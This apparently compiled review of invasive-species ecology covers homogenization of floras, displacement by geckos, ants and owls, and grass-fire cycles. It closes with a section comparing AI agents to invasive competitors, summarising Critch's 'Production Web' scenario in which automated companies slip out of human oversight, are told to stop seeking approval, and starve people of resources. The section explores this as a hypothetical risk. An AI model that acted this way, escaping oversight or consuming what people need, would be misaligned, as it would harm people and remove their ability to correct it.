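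The change in similarity between places also depends on the kind of organism. In the early North American studies that Olden collected, the average change ranged from −10.7 to +20.3 percentage points for fish, but only from −0.6 to +2.6 points for plants. Fish faunas usually have far fewer species than floras, so a few stocked species such as carp and brown trout can change the similarity index a great deal. The comparison is rough because the studies used several indices and covered areas of very different sizes.

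We can't tell from a general synthesis what has happened to regional floras, or from studies of regional floras whether individual meadows are becoming more alike. Winter and colleagues warn that comparing whole regions may overestimate how much local plant communities have converged, because two species on the same national list may never grow together.

Similarity indices can also stay level when all the species are replaced. If two islands had only the same 100 native plants and later had only the same 100 alien ones, their Jaccard index would be 1 both times. Blowes and colleagues stress that the lack of a strong overall trend does not mean people have had little effect.

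### Whether added species make up for lost distinctness

Ecologists also disagree about how much homogenization matters when most places have more species than before. Daru and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the spread of alien species might compensate for the loss of natives, but they judge this true "only to a point". Most regions in their study had gained local richness while places within them became more alike. *Taxonomic homogenization of woodland plant communities over 70 years*, a study of woods in the English county of Dorset by Keith, Newton and colleagues, describes homogenization as "a form of biodiversity loss" in its own right.

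The argument that gains in species compensate for losses is strongest for a single place. Visitors to an island with 190 plant species will probably see more kinds of flower than visitors did when it had 100, and bees and grazing animals may have more to eat. An ecologist studying erosion on a hillside may reasonably ask which plants grow there now rather than whether they also grow elsewhere.

The result is much worse for the world as a whole, because a common grass that naturalizes on one more island adds no species to the world's total, while the extinction of an endemic permanently removes one. If each island in the example gained another 500 common species, the world would still have lost the 20 endemics. Winter and colleagues therefore argue that using species richness alone to set conservation priorities can mislead.

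Homogenization is harder to judge when no species go extinct. In the second row of the table, both islands still have all their endemics, and only the endemics' share of the flora has changed. People who value the character of each place would already see a loss, while those who value only the survival of species would not. Yang and colleagues also suggest that tourists might find a less distinctive region less attractive. Calling homogenization a form of biodiversity loss does not settle the disagreement, because it assumes that differences between places are part of biodiversity.

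A practical argument for keeping floras distinct is that it spreads risk. If the same grass covers the pastures of both islands, one new disease could ruin both. Daru and colleagues point to growing evidence that variety between places helps ecosystems keep functioning as conditions change. Winter and colleagues argue similarly that evolutionary variety may help plant communities respond to change.

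Their own figures show only small changes in evolutionary variety. Within the average European region, the mean evolutionary distance between species fell by about 0.3%, because the added species tended to be relatives of plants that already grew in Europe. Across Europe as a whole, it rose by about 1%. These numbers suggest that 470 extra species per region added little evolutionary variety, but they are weak evidence that the floras have become less able to cope with change.

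Keeping regional floras distinct and preventing global extinctions require different priorities. Yang and colleagues call for stricter controls on trade and transport and for protecting native vegetation. Import controls preserve the differences between floras even where no native species is in danger. A government that cared only about preventing global extinctions might spend more of its money on weeding around its rarest endemics.

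## Invasive animals that displace natives by competition

Bird records suggest that invasive animals have rarely eliminated a native species by competition, even though animals, unlike plants, can bite, chase and kill their rivals. Szabo, Khwaja and colleagues (2012), in *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions*, counted 141 bird species and 138 subspecies that have disappeared from the wild, or probably have, since 1500. Invasive alien species helped cause 152 of these 279 losses.

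| How the alien species did harm | Extinct birds affected |
|---|---|
| Predation | 117 |
| Habitat degradation | 31 |
| Disease | 29 |
| Competition | 6 |

The rows overlap because alien species can harm one bird in several ways. Competition played a part in about 4% of the 152 losses and predation in 77%. Competition had a larger share in Sax and Gaines's count, 18 of 100 land vertebrates, so the figure depends on which animals ecologists include and how they assign causes. Szabo and colleagues counted a factor only if it caused at least a tenth of the decline, and they inferred the cause of some older extinctions from what was harming other birds in the same place.

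Neither count includes native species that a competitor has pushed out of most of their range but not driven extinct. Ecologists can still experiment on those species, so most of the good evidence about how animals compete comes from them.

### Using up food and fighting over it

Animal ecologists often call resource competition "exploitation competition" to distinguish it from interference competition, in which animals harm rivals directly, for example by driving them away from food, shelter or territory. Exploitation harms a native only where the resource is scarce, but an aggressive invader can keep a native out of good shelter even when food is plentiful.

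Aggression can also decide whether two species coexist. Suppose each invader, by eating shared food, harms natives 0.8 times as much as it harms its own species. This ratio is below 1, so the native species can recover when rare. If the invaders also attack natives and increase that harm by half, the ratio rises to 1.2 and the native species declines.

### House geckos on Pacific buildings

The common house gecko, *Hemidactylus frenatus*, is an Asian lizard that hunts insects at night. People have accidentally carried it to many Pacific islands since the 1930s, and it has largely replaced the all-female mourning gecko, *Lepidodactylus lugubris*, on buildings there. *Invasions and Competitive Displacement among House Geckos in the Tropical Pacific* (Case, Bolger and Petren, 1994) reports that mourning geckos were almost nine times as abundant on buildings on islands without house geckos as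 on islands with them. Other differences between the islands may have contributed to this gap, but the proportion of house geckos also rose over time in repeated surveys of buildings in Hawaii and Fiji.

Petren and Case (1996), in *An Experimental Demonstration of Exploitation Competition in an Ongoing Invasion*, investigated how the house gecko displaces the mourning gecko. The two species eat almost exactly the same insects, and both did better when insects were more abundant, so food was limiting them. House geckos reduced the insects to a lower level than mourning geckos did. Mourning geckos then caught less food, lost body condition, reproduced less and survived less well. Adding more mourning geckos had a negligible effect on house geckos. Fighting did not account for the harm to mourning geckos.

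The result is close to what the competitive exclusion principle predicts when two species eat the same food but differ greatly in competitive strength. House geckos are larger, run faster and get in each other's way less while feeding. Their advantage was greatest when insects gathered in one place at one time, as they do around an electric light. People may therefore have made the competition much worse by lighting their buildings.

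The measured declines were in towns and suburbs, and the mourning gecko remains one of the most widespread lizards in the Pacific. In a 1991 review of island reptiles, Case and Bolger concluded that competition had changed species' abundance and habitat use, but that established populations usually went extinct only because of predators.

### Night geckos of the Mascarene Islands

The same house gecko has contributed to much heavier losses in the Indian Ocean. Night geckos of the genus *Nactus* disappeared from Réunion, Rodrigues and the main island of Mauritius. At the start of this century, the three known surviving species lived only on five Mauritian islets that house geckos had not reached. Cole, Jones and Harris (2005), in *The need for enemy-free space*, tested whether house geckos could have caused this pattern by keeping night geckos out of shelter.

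The researchers built four round enclosures, each three metres across, with a pit of rocks and leaf litter in the middle as a daytime shelter. Each enclosure first held 12 adults of a single species. For eight nights the researchers recorded how far the geckos were from the shelter eight hours after sunset, when geckos normally start to return. They then put six house geckos and six night geckos together in each enclosure and repeated the measurements.

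Both species of night gecko stayed about twice as far from the shelter when house geckos were present, while the house geckos' distance from it did not change significantly. The house geckos stalked, lunged at and bit the night geckos, and ate one male. Four individuals of the smaller night gecko species lost toes or tails. Size alone can't explain the outcome, because the smaller night gecko averaged 0.7 grams and the house gecko 3.0, but the larger night gecko weighed 3.5 grams and was still displaced.

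The experiment was small, for ethical reasons. Each night gecko species shared only two enclosures with house geckos, so the result depends on repeated observations of the same few animals. It also measured distance from shelter, not deaths. Cole and colleagues infer that geckos kept from shelter are easier prey and more exposed to cyclones. This is likely, but they could not test it without releasing house geckos on an islet with night geckos.

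In an experiment on Mediterranean islets, biologists released the Italian wall lizard, *Podarcis sicula*, where a related native, *P. melisellensis*, already lived, and the results suggested that the newcomer was excluding the native. In later enclosure experiments, young Italian wall lizards aggressively took the spots with the best temperatures, which slowed the natives' growth.

Predators probably did much of the killing in the Mascarenes. Brown rats lived on the islet of Gunners Quoin from the mid-nineteenth century until 1995 and exterminated several larger reptile species there, but a population of small night geckos survived. Islands with both house geckos and introduced mammals lost their night geckos. Cole and colleagues conclude that competition and predation acted together, because house geckos forced night geckos out of shelter and the mammals then caught them.

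The comparison isn't perfect, because the invaded islands had cats, ship rats and musk shrews, which may be worse for geckos than brown rats. But Flat Island, north of Mauritius, provides further evidence that house geckos matter. Cats and ship rats had lived there, and house geckos occupied almost the whole island. In 2003, searchers found night geckos on one outcrop of crumbling volcanic rock covering less than 500 square metres, the only known place where night geckos lived alongside house geckos.

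Cole and colleagues attribute this refuge to differences in the animals' feet. House geckos cling with broad toe pads, while night geckos grip with thin, clawed toes. The researchers used a spring scale to measure the force needed to pull 20 house geckos off four surfaces. The geckos came off more easily from surfaces with more loose material, because the grains stuck to their pads, and most easily from the crumbling rock. A refuge can therefore depend on differences in the animals' bodies rather than in their diets.

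### Argentine ants and the natives they replace

Ants compete by depleting food and by fighting. Native ant species are often thought to face a trade-off between finding food quickly and defending it, but invasive ants can be good at both. They are also often extremely numerous, partly because they have escaped many of their natural enemies.

Tercel, Cuff and colleagues (2023), in *Non‐native ants drive dramatic declines in animal community diversity*, combined 46 articles that compared similar places with and without introduced ants, or the same places before and after the ants arrived or were removed. They excluded heavily disturbed sites, where other changes might have harmed the natives first. Among the animal groups that researchers counted, invaded places had about 54% fewer species and 43% fewer individuals. Native ants were among the worst affected. They attribute the losses to both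 competition and predation, since introduced ants also eat other insects, including other ants.

The Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, a South American species now established on five continents, is the most thoroughly studied of these invaders. *Impact of the Invasive Argentine Ant in Citrus Agroecosystems* reports 16 ant species in uninvaded orchards and 10 in invaded ones, where 99% of the ants collected belonged to two species, the Argentine ant and the tiny native *Plagiolepis pygmaea*.

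Long-term surveys give better evidence about whether natives can persist. In *Pervasive and persistent effects of ant invasion and fragmentation*, Achury, Holway and Suarez (2020) resurveyed 40 patches of scrub in and around San Diego, California, after 21 years, using the same kind of traps in the same places at the same time of year. Argentine ants had spread to about 37% more of the traps, and their average number per trap had more than doubled.

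In Rice Canyon, a 78-hectare patch that the researchers sampled eight times, the number of native ground-foraging ant species fell from 14 to 4. Argentine ants were originally concentrated near the urban edges, but by 2017 they were reaching further into the patches. Smaller patches had no interior far enough from the houses to remain a refuge. The researchers found no *Neivamyrmex* army ants anywhere in the new survey, and they had expected army ants to be especially sensitive to the combination of invasion and habitat loss.

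Construction had cut Rice Canyon off from other scrub only in 1993, so some of its ants may have been dying out because of that isolation. Across all 40 patches, the relationship between a patch's area and its number of native ants had not changed in 21 years, which suggests that much of the damage had happened by 1996. In New Zealand cities, by contrast, Argentine ant populations have declined and native ants appear to have recovered.

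### Whether an invasive ant has caused a global extinction

No ant species appears to have gone globally extinct as a documented result of competition from Argentine ants or any other invasive ant. The best-known claim of mass extermination concerned Madeira, an Atlantic island of 737 square kilometres. The big-headed ant, *Pheidole megacephala*, from tropical Africa, swarmed there in the 1850s, and the Argentine ant did so in the 1890s. For much of the twentieth century, entomologists repeated the claim that these ants had wiped out most or all of the island's native ants.

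Wetterer, Espadaler and colleagues (2006), in *Long-term impact of exotic ants on the native ants of Madeira*, reviewed the nineteenth-century accounts and found that nobody had measured any effect on native ants. The swarms described in those accounts probably never left the coastal lowlands, which make up less than a tenth of the island. By 2002 the Argentine ant occupied about 6% of Madeira and the big-headed ant about 0.3%. Surveys between 1999 and 2002 found nine of the ten native ant species.

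The missing species, *Temnothorax wollastoni*, is known only from Madeira, where Thomas Wollaston collected it in the mid-nineteenth century. Wetterer and colleagues think it probably survives, since most of the island is free of both invaders. They suggest much of Madeira is too cool for one invader and perhaps too moist for the other. A native ant, *Lasius grandis*, which lives on about 84% of the island, may also keep them out.

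Invasive ants have done more damage on smaller or warmer islands. In 1908 the entomologist William Wheeler reported finding only big-headed ants on the tiny Caribbean island of Culebrita. He thought they had very likely exterminated every other ant there, although he had no earlier species list for comparison. In Bermuda, big-headed and Argentine ants together occupy most of the land, and the 18 other ant species recorded there are inconspicuous or very rare. These are local losses and declines, and some of the affected species may live elsewhere.

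The lack of known extinctions is weaker evidence for ants than for birds, because hardly anyone has looked. AntWiki's *Conservation status* gives a total of 14,578 living species and subspecies of ants. LaPolla and Feitosa's *2023 Report of the Ant Specialist Group* (2024) describes an IUCN group of 14 members whose plans for 2021 to 2025 began with assessing the Red List status of ants. An invasion could have wiped out an ant confined to one valley without anyone noticing.

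### Yellow crazy ants as predators

The yellow crazy ant, *Anoplolepis gracilipes*, has caused a collapse of red land crabs on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, but largely by killing them rather than by competing with them. The crabs eat fallen leaves and seedlings, which the ants do not depend on. The ants spray formic acid at crabs that cross their colonies, and have killed millions of them. They feed partly on the dead crabs and partly on honeydew, a sugary liquid that they collect from sap-sucking insects. The honeydew allows the ants to remain numerous after they have killed nearly all the crabs in an area.

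Where the crabs disappear, seedlings survive and leaf litter builds up, which changes the forest floor for many other animals. The ants also compete for food with other ants and with insect-eating animals. If native animals decline after the invasion, ecologists therefore have to work out which ones lost food, which ones the ants killed and which ones lost their habitat.

In Samoa, too, it is hard to tell competition from predation. Hoffmann, Auina and Stanley (2014), in *Targeted Research to Improve Invasive Species Management*, compared parts of Nuʻutele island infested with yellow crazy ants to uninfested parts. The infested area had few other ants larger than the yellow crazy ant, and fewer spiders and crabs. Competition could explain the missing ants but is unlikely to explain the scarcity of crabs. The spiders might have starved because yellow crazy ants ate their prey, or the ants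 might have eaten them.

### Barred owls and spotted owls

Ecologists have removed barred owls to test how much harm they do, as they have with invasive plants. The species spread west from eastern North America during the twentieth century. It is not strictly alien, because it flew there, although people may have helped by planting trees and suppressing fires on the Great Plains. It met the northern spotted owl, a threatened subspecies that had already lost much of its old forest to logging, in the forests of the Pacific coast. Barred owls are larger and more aggressive than spotted owls, eat a wider range of prey and live closer together.

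In 2021 the ecologist David Wiens and his colleagues published the results of an experiment in Washington, Oregon and California in which crews killed barred owls in some areas and left them alone in others. The researchers compared spotted owls in both kinds of area before and after the removals began. A hard winter or a poor year for prey should affect both, so the difference between them is good evidence for the effect of removal.

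Spotted owls survived much better where crews removed barred owls. Dispersal and the number of new birds joining the population also improved, but by less. After removals began, spotted owl numbers fell by about 0.2% a year in areas with removals and 12.1% a year in areas without them. At those rates, a population would be at about 96% of its original size after 20 years with removals and about 8% without them.

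The barred owl removal experiment is stronger evidence of harm from a competitor than ecologists have for almost any invasive plant. It also suggests that animal competitors can harm natives fast enough for biologists to observe, while a plant invasion may take centuries to eliminate a native. But the treated populations stopped declining and did not recover, and barred owls would return if crews stopped killing them. The experiment also did not separate the effects of losing food and losing territory, because removal relieves both.

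In August 2024 the United States Fish and Wildlife Service approved a strategy under which trained shooters may kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years. The strategy does not require any landowner or agency to kill owls. Animal welfare groups sued to stop it, and in October 2025 the Senate rejected a resolution that would have overturned it. Even full use of the permits would not remove barred owls from the whole region, so the strategy amounts to maintaining refuges for spotted owls indefinitely.

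### The sooty crayfish

A competitor may have helped drive the sooty crayfish, *Pacifastacus nigrescens*, extinct. The species lived in streams around San Francisco Bay. Nobody has confirmed a living one for more than a century, and the IUCN lists it as extinct. The causes usually suspected are competition from the signal crayfish, *P. leniusculus*, a relative from further north that people introduced to California around the turn of the twentieth century, and harvesting for food.

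Fishing and competition should have caused different patterns of decline. If fishing was the cause, the native species should have declined first in the streams nearest the markets, including those that signal crayfish never reached. If competition was the cause, the native species should have survived longest in streams without signal crayfish, however heavily people fished there. No surveys from the time allow that comparison. The growth of San Francisco also damaged streams, and fishing could have made the native species so scarce that a few invaders were enough to eliminate it.

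The best evidence that competition could have eliminated the sooty crayfish comes from a living relative, the Shasta crayfish of northeastern California. It has lost much of its range to signal crayfish, which are more aggressive, grow faster and produce more young. Harvest is not among the main explanations for its decline. Signal crayfish could plausibly have eliminated the sooty crayfish too, but this evidence does not show that they reached its streams before it died out.

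In Europe, signal crayfish also harm native crayfish by spreading crayfish plague, a disease that they usually survive but that kills European crayfish in large numbers. The plague can therefore eliminate the native crayfish in a stream before competition has much effect. Disease is a less likely explanation for the extinction of the sooty crayfish, because North American crayfish generally resist the infection.

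### When a competitor eliminates a native

In all of these cases, the invader did much less damage where natives had a refuge. Night geckos on Flat Island survived cats, rats and house geckos on one patch of crumbling rock. On Madeira, the worst swarms did not reach nine tenths of the island, so native ants had refuge there. Native ants in San Diego's small patches of scrub had no refuge once Argentine ants moved inward from the edges.

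As with plants, an invader is more likely to reach every refuge when the native species has a small range. Invasion displaced the mourning gecko from buildings across much of the Pacific without bringing it close to extinction, but a single successful invasion could eliminate a night gecko confined to one island. The sooty crayfish was similarly vulnerable because it lived in a limited set of streams beside a growing city.

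Aggression can speed up the decline and extend it to places where food is plentiful, but it does not seem to be enough on its own to cause extinction, at least for reptiles. The night geckos probably died out because house geckos drove them into the open, where introduced mammals caught them. This helps explain why extinction records rarely list competition. An assessor who knew about the mammals but not the fights over shelter would list only predation.

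Predators and disease can also eliminate a native species that competition alone would only have made scarce. Under the coexistence condition, a native can persist at a small fraction of its former numbers, but extra deaths that a large population could withstand may eliminate the small one that remains. Invasive plants rarely bring predators or diseases that kill native plants directly, although goats, rats and slugs often kill them on islands.

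The experiments also suggest how to help a native species survive alongside a competitor that cannot be removed. Fewer than half of attempts to eradicate invasive ants succeed, according to Tercel and colleagues, and in 2005 there was no known way to eradicate established populations of small geckos. Cole and colleagues therefore proposed building shelters out of crumbly material that night geckos can climb but house geckos cannot.

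## How invasive grasses replace woodland and shrubland through fire

Some invasive grasses do most of their damage by causing frequent fires on land that seldom burned, whereas invasive ants, geckos and owls displace natives by eating their food, taking their shelter or attacking them. The fires kill native plants that had been living beside the grass, and the grass grows back first. The ecologists Carla D'Antonio and Peter Vitousek called this the grass–fire cycle in *Biological Invasions by Exotic Grasses, the Grass/Fire Cycle, and Global Change* (1992).

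### How the cycle starts and repeats

The best-studied example is the dry woodland of Hawaiʻi Volcanoes National Park. Before the 1960s, it had open stands of a native tree, ʻōhiʻa, above native shrubs, with patches of lichen, moss and sedge on the ground between them (Tunison, D'Antonio and Loh, 2001, *Fire and Invasive Plants in Hawai‘i Volcanoes National Park*). Fires had little fuel to carry them between shrubs, and only five small ones burned there before 1965.

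Two tall grasses, beardgrass from tropical America and broomsedge from the southeastern United States, then filled the gaps. A botanical survey of the park's lowlands in 1959 found neither, but by 1966 botanists described them as dominant in many kinds of vegetation. They spread without anyone clearing the woodland, although feral goats may have helped by eating competing shrubs.

Grass blades are thin and dry out quickly, and dead blades stay standing among living ones. In Hawaii, invasive grasses could burn during most of the year, even at a relative humidity of 85 to 90%, according to a summary of Hughes, Vitousek and Tunison (1991), *Alien grass invasion and fire in the seasonal submontane zone of Hawaii*. After the grasses invaded, lava, a campfire or lightning could start a fire that spread across a whole slope.

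Fire kills the above-ground parts of every native plant in the park. Beardgrass and broomsedge resprout from the base within 96 hours, which few of the dominant natives can do. With fewer trees standing, wind speeds near the ground rise and the next fire spreads faster. Molasses grass, an African species, often takes over at this stage. Its seeds were already in the soil, but beardgrass had arrived first and kept it sparse. Its dense mats suppress native seedlings, and the site ends up with two to three times as much alien grass by weight as before the fire.

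### Why fire differs from competition

A fire-promoting grass can eliminate a native plant without outcompeting it for light, water or nutrients. In the equation for population growth, *N* × [*b*(*R*) − *m*], competition lowers the birth rate *b* and fire raises the death rate *m*, so the native might die out even if it is the better competitor for water.

Having different needs also protects native plants less from fire than from competition. A deep-rooted tree that shares little water with a shallow-rooted grass would normally be safe from it, but the tree still burns in fires the grass fuels. Fire also makes it harder for a rare native to recover, because each grass plant adds fuel for fires that kill natives and clear space for more grass.

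Whether the trees recover then depends on the interval between fires. If a fire kills 55% of the trees and the survivors' numbers grow by 1% a year, the population needs about 80 years to recover. Some of the Hawaiian woodland burned in 1970 and again in 1987. To recover from such a loss in those 17 years, its tree population would have needed to grow by almost 5% a year.

Fire can also kill native plants in places that would otherwise be refuges. A shrub on poor soil may escape the grass's shade but still be close enough to burning grass to die from the heat. In the Hawaiian fires, though, a few ʻōhiʻa trees on mounds of bare lava escaped the worst of the fire because little grass grew around them. Small patches presumably protect plants less well than large ones, because a larger share of their area is close to the flames.

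### Fire records from one Hawaiian park

Hawaiʻi Volcanoes National Park has kept detailed fire records since 1924. Tunison and colleagues report that after the grasses spread, fires became about three times as frequent and nearly 60 times as large. Their average fire size for the earlier period, 2.5 hectares, seems to leave out about 80 hectares burned in three fires started by lava. Including those fires raises the average to 4.8 hectares and reduces the increase in size to about 30-fold. The table, recalculated from their records, separates the fires by cause.

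| Cause of fire | Fires, 1924–63 | Average size (hectares) | Fires, 1964–95 | Average size (hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32 | 2.7 | 55 | 86 |
| Lava | 3 | 27 | 30 | 152 |
| Other | 0 | – | 12 | 390 |
| All | 35 | 4.8 | 97 | 144 |

The volcano became more active in the late 1960s and more visitors came, so there would have been more fires whatever was growing there. Tunison and colleagues concede that they cannot strictly separate the effect of the extra ignitions from that of the grass. But more visitors do not explain why the average fire that people started became about 30 times as large. The location of the fires is also evidence that the grasses contributed, since 90% of the fires between 1965 and 1995 were in the two ecosystems that fire-promoting grasses had invaded.

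In the coastal grassland and scrub, one of those two ecosystems, the grasses spread because park staff began removing feral goats in 1970 as a conservation measure. Within two years, tall perennial grasses had largely replaced the turf that the goats had kept short. The fires that followed did less harm there than in the woodland because a native grass and two or three shrubs tolerate burning. Hawaiians had burned those lowlands for centuries to clear fields and to encourage the grass they used for thatch.

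Fires burned in Hawaiʻi long before people arrived. *Primary Succession on a Hawaiian Dryland Chronosequence* dates charcoal from one dry shrubland to about 7,400 years ago. But Smith and Tunison (1992), in *Fire and Alien Plants in Hawai`i*, concluded that natural fires were too irregular and infrequent to have shaped the evolution of most native plants.

Across Hawaii, both the number of fires and the area they burn have risen more than fivefold over the past century, and the U.S. Forest Service names grasses and human ignitions as important contributors. Fire destroyed much of the town of Lahaina, on Maui, in August 2023. *Tragedy in Lahaina* (Parsons and Martin 2023) explains that invasive grasses make such fires worse because they dry quickly, decay slowly and cover large areas without a break. The paper describes how grass burns in general and doesn't establish how much of the Lahaina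 fire's spread was due to alien grass.

### What the fires did to native plants

Tunison and colleagues compared burned and unburned ground at 14 sites in the dry woodland, 4 to 17 years after fire. On average, fire had killed 55% of the ʻōhiʻa trees. The surviving trees mostly resprouted from the base, and the sprouts were only three to five metres tall after 17 years. The researchers found no ʻōhiʻa seedlings in any recently burned woodland.

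After the fires, native shrub cover fell nearly a hundredfold. Pūkiawe, previously the most common shrub, almost disappeared from most burned areas, while another shrub, ʻaʻaliʻi, regrew from seed to about its former abundance. Alien grass cover rose by a third on average.

These averages describe the ground between the refuges. The researchers discarded any survey line that crossed a prominent lava mound or rock outcrop, because fewer alien plants grow there. The loss across the whole landscape would therefore be somewhat smaller.

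Even without fire, the grass slows the growth of native woody plants in the same woodland. In 1991, D'Antonio, Hughes and colleagues cleared the grass from plots 20 metres square and kept it out for three years (*The response of native species to removal of invasive exotic grasses*). Two native shrubs grew significantly more there than in plots where the grass remained. D'Antonio later estimated that the grass reduced the growth of native woody plants by 40%, according to Environment Hawai`i's *Climate Change Forces New Understanding of Plant Invasions in Hawai`i Ecosystems* (2014). Slower growth over decades could well thin out the natives, but this is much milder than losing nearly all the shrub cover in a fire.

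D'Antonio, Hughes and Tunison (2011), in *Long term impacts of invasive grasses and subsequent fire*, recounted plants along lines they had last surveyed 17 years earlier. In invaded woodland that had not burned, native understory plants were still abundant and largely unchanged, while beardgrass had declined by about 40%. Where a fire in 1970 had converted woodland to alien grassland, native cover had not increased in 37 years, even though the site had not burned again.

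Environment Hawai`i reports that in the unburned woodland, beardgrass had fallen by more than 75% by 2012, but ʻōhiʻa had also fallen by half and pūkiawe by a quarter. D'Antonio attributed this to hotter, drier summers. Some of the native losses in such woodlands would therefore have happened without fire.

### Feedbacks that weaken with time

The grasses also changed the soil. In the 1990s, researchers found that the grasses had caused soil microbes to turn nitrogen into forms that plants can use two to four times as fast as before. This helped the grasses grow, because they were short of nitrogen. Yelenik and D'Antonio (2013), in *Self-reinforcing impacts of plant invasions change over time*, returned to the same sites and found that the rate had dropped to its pre-invasion level. Rainfall was similar in both periods, so it did not explain the drop, and soil samples kept equally moist in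 the laboratory showed much the same decline.

They then planted seedlings of seven native and alien woody species, adding nitrogen to some plots to imitate the early invasion and thinning the grass in others to imitate its later decline. Five species responded similarly to both treatments. The other two, the native koa and the invasive faya from the Canary Islands, are nitrogen-fixing trees and did better under the late conditions. Faya grows faster, and birds carry its seeds, whereas koa is sparse in the area and spreads slowly. The grass's decline therefore mostly benefited another invader.

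D'Antonio, Yelenik and Mack (2017), in *Ecosystem vs. community recovery 25 years after grass invasions and fire*, found the same pattern in total plant growth. In the 1990s the burned sites produced about 65% less plant material each year than unburned woodland. By 2012 their production was indistinguishable, because of faya rather than a return of native plants.

This is good evidence that an invader's effect on its surroundings can fade without management, so today's grassland may not be permanent. It is weaker evidence about fire, because the burned sites had not burned since 1987, so nobody tested whether the link between grass and fire had weakened too. Other Hawaiian studies suggest that this link often persists, since *Invasive‐dominated grasslands in Hawaiʻi are resilient to disturbance* reports that the same grasses generally return when invaded grassland burns.

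### Grass and fire on the mainland

Most evidence for the cycle comes from single sites. *Invasive grasses increase fire occurrence and frequency across US ecoregions* (Fusco, Finn and colleagues, 2019) tested 12 invasive grasses over more than a third of the contiguous United States. It used fire records from 2000 to 2015 to compare 500-metre-wide squares that had dense infestations with nearby squares that had none.

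For eight of the 12 grasses, invaded squares were 27 to 230% more likely to have burned than uninvaded ones. The largest increase was for common Mediterranean grass in the southwestern deserts, where 16.5% of invaded squares had burned, compared with 5% of the others. For all six species with enough data to test, fires were also 24 to 150% more frequent in invaded squares.

The best-known of the eight is cheatgrass, a small annual that dries out early in the season and fills the gaps between sagebrush plants in the Great Basin. Mack and D'Antonio (1998), in *Impacts of biological invasions on disturbance regimes*, report that grass and fire together have converted large areas of shrubland there to alien annual grasses. In the 2019 comparison, however, fires in cheatgrass squares were smaller than fires nearby. Fusco and colleagues suggest this is because cheatgrass often grows near towns,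 where crews put fires out sooner. Once they accounted for people, climate and terrain, none of the grass species predicted fire size.

Red brome, which researchers had linked to more frequent fires in the southwestern deserts, was among three grasses for which the likelihood of fire did not differ significantly between invaded and uninvaded squares. The grasses also explained at most 5.9% of the variation in the models. Fusco and colleagues attribute this partly to data pooled from many sources and think their estimates are probably too low. But fire also helps these grasses spread, so some squares may have become invaded because they burned, which would exaggerate the grasses' apparent effect on fire. According to *Research gaps limit understanding of invasion‑fire cycles* (2025), ecologists still need to establish how much the cycle contributes to plant invasions compared with seed supply,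 climate and other causes.

In northern Australia, the African gamba grass grows much more densely than the local grasses. Bowman, MacDermott and colleagues (2014), in *A grass–fire cycle eliminates an obligate-seeding tree in a tropical savanna*, studied a plantation of the native conifer *Callitris intratropica* that gamba grass had invaded. Very many adult trees had died. Where there was more grass, the canopy was thinner and the surviving trees had leaves only near the top. This conifer can return after a severe fire only from seed, so a second fire before the seedlings mature can eliminate it from a site. Bowman and colleagues also note that ecologists have blamed the tree's decline across the region on flammable native grasses. A native grass can drive the same cycle if it burns readily and recovers quickly.

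### Other invaders that change their surroundings

Mack and D'Antonio found 58 studies in which invaders were associated with changes in fire, erosion or other disturbances. Fourteen distinct cases involved grasses that made fires more frequent or more intense. In at least two of these, in Hawaiʻi and Idaho, the cycle of grass invasion and fire began without any earlier disturbance.

Some woody invaders suppress fire instead. On Australian floodplains, observers have watched fires go out as they entered thickets of the shrub *Mimosa pigra*, where little grows at ground level. In Florida, the pepper tree shades out the grasses that used to carry fire through prairies. This helps its fire-sensitive seedlings survive, but prairie plants that depend on regular burning lose their habitat.

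Other invaders alter water and soil. Alien trees and shrubs in South Africa's fynbos shrubland have used enough water to halve the flow of some streams. In California's coastal prairies, feral pigs dig up about 7.4% of the ground each year, compared with about 1% for gophers and other native diggers. Like fire, these changes can harm native plants that never grow next to the invader.

### Species lost and species at risk

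Nobody appears to have documented a global extinction caused by grass-fuelled fire. Downey and Richardson count altered fire among the ways alien plants do harm, and they found no native plant that alien plants alone had driven extinct.

One reason these fires have caused few documented extinctions is that the native plants whose losses have been measured best are widespread. ʻŌhiʻa also forms rain forest, which fire-promoting grasses have not widely invaded, and pūkiawe grows high on the mountains as well as in the dry woodland. A species confined to dry lowlands is in more danger, particularly if it cannot resprout. Smith and Tunison report that two Hawaiian lowland trees, lama and wiliwili, do not resprout after fire.

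Prosser and Brain examined the causes of decline for plants that the US government lists as threatened or endangered. Fire was the second most important cause for 144 species, slightly more than any other cause ranked second. They did not record what had burned, so the number of species threatened by fires in alien grasses is unknown, though it must be smaller. Fire can also kill plants much faster than the slow exclusion behind an extinction debt. If a species survives only on one grassy slope, a single fire could kill all its living plants.

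Restoration in the Hawaiian park does not remove that danger. Tunison and colleagues write that staff aim to establish native plants that tolerate fire and can persist among the alien grasses. They have had most success burning the grass deliberately and sowing seed before it recovers. Pūkiawe and other shrubs that fire kills are poor candidates for this planting, so they still depend on keeping fire out of unburned woodland.

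## How AI agents might harm people by competing for resources

An AI agent is a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, such as writing software or negotiating purchases. Agents run on computers, which need scarce chips as well as the electricity, land and water that people also use. Some researchers argue that a large enough population of agents could gradually leave people with too little, much as a stronger competitor draws a resource down below what a native plant needs. Nobody has observed this, so the case for it rests on economic models and stories about how companies might behave.

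### Companies that trade without people

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes an imagined economy called the Production Web. Companies that buy software to do managers' jobs outcompete those that don't. The most automated companies, in sectors such as materials, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another. They retire their staff on generous terms and sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can show in court that they do harm. Regulators lose track of how they operate. By the time people realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Resources that humans need but the machines can do without, such as farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, gradually run out.

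Critch told three versions of the story. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another, and in the last the banks automate too. All three end the same way because companies are under the same pressure to produce more. He compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant, who will get there no matter who is in front. Correcting or shutting down one AI system would therefore not be enough, and he suggests also reducing the competitive pressure on all companies.

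In this scenario, people die mostly from side effects of what the machines do. The machines do not need the oxygen that people breathe, just as broomsedge does not need the shrubs that die in the fires it fuels.

A company that served its owners faithfully would not let them suffocate, so the story has to include a way for the owners to lose control. For example, a board might tell its automated chief executive to stop asking for approval because the delays lose sales. Even if every board preferred that all companies slow down, none would want to do so alone.

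The strength of that pressure depends on how much it costs to look after people. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One reinvests all its profits and grows 10% a year, while the other spends 1% of its profits on supporting people and grows 9.9%. The second company would take about 760 years to fall to half the size of the first. If it spent 30% and grew 7%, it would take only about 25 years. Food and shelter for everyone might be a tiny expense in a very rich economy, but constant human oversight could slow a company far more.

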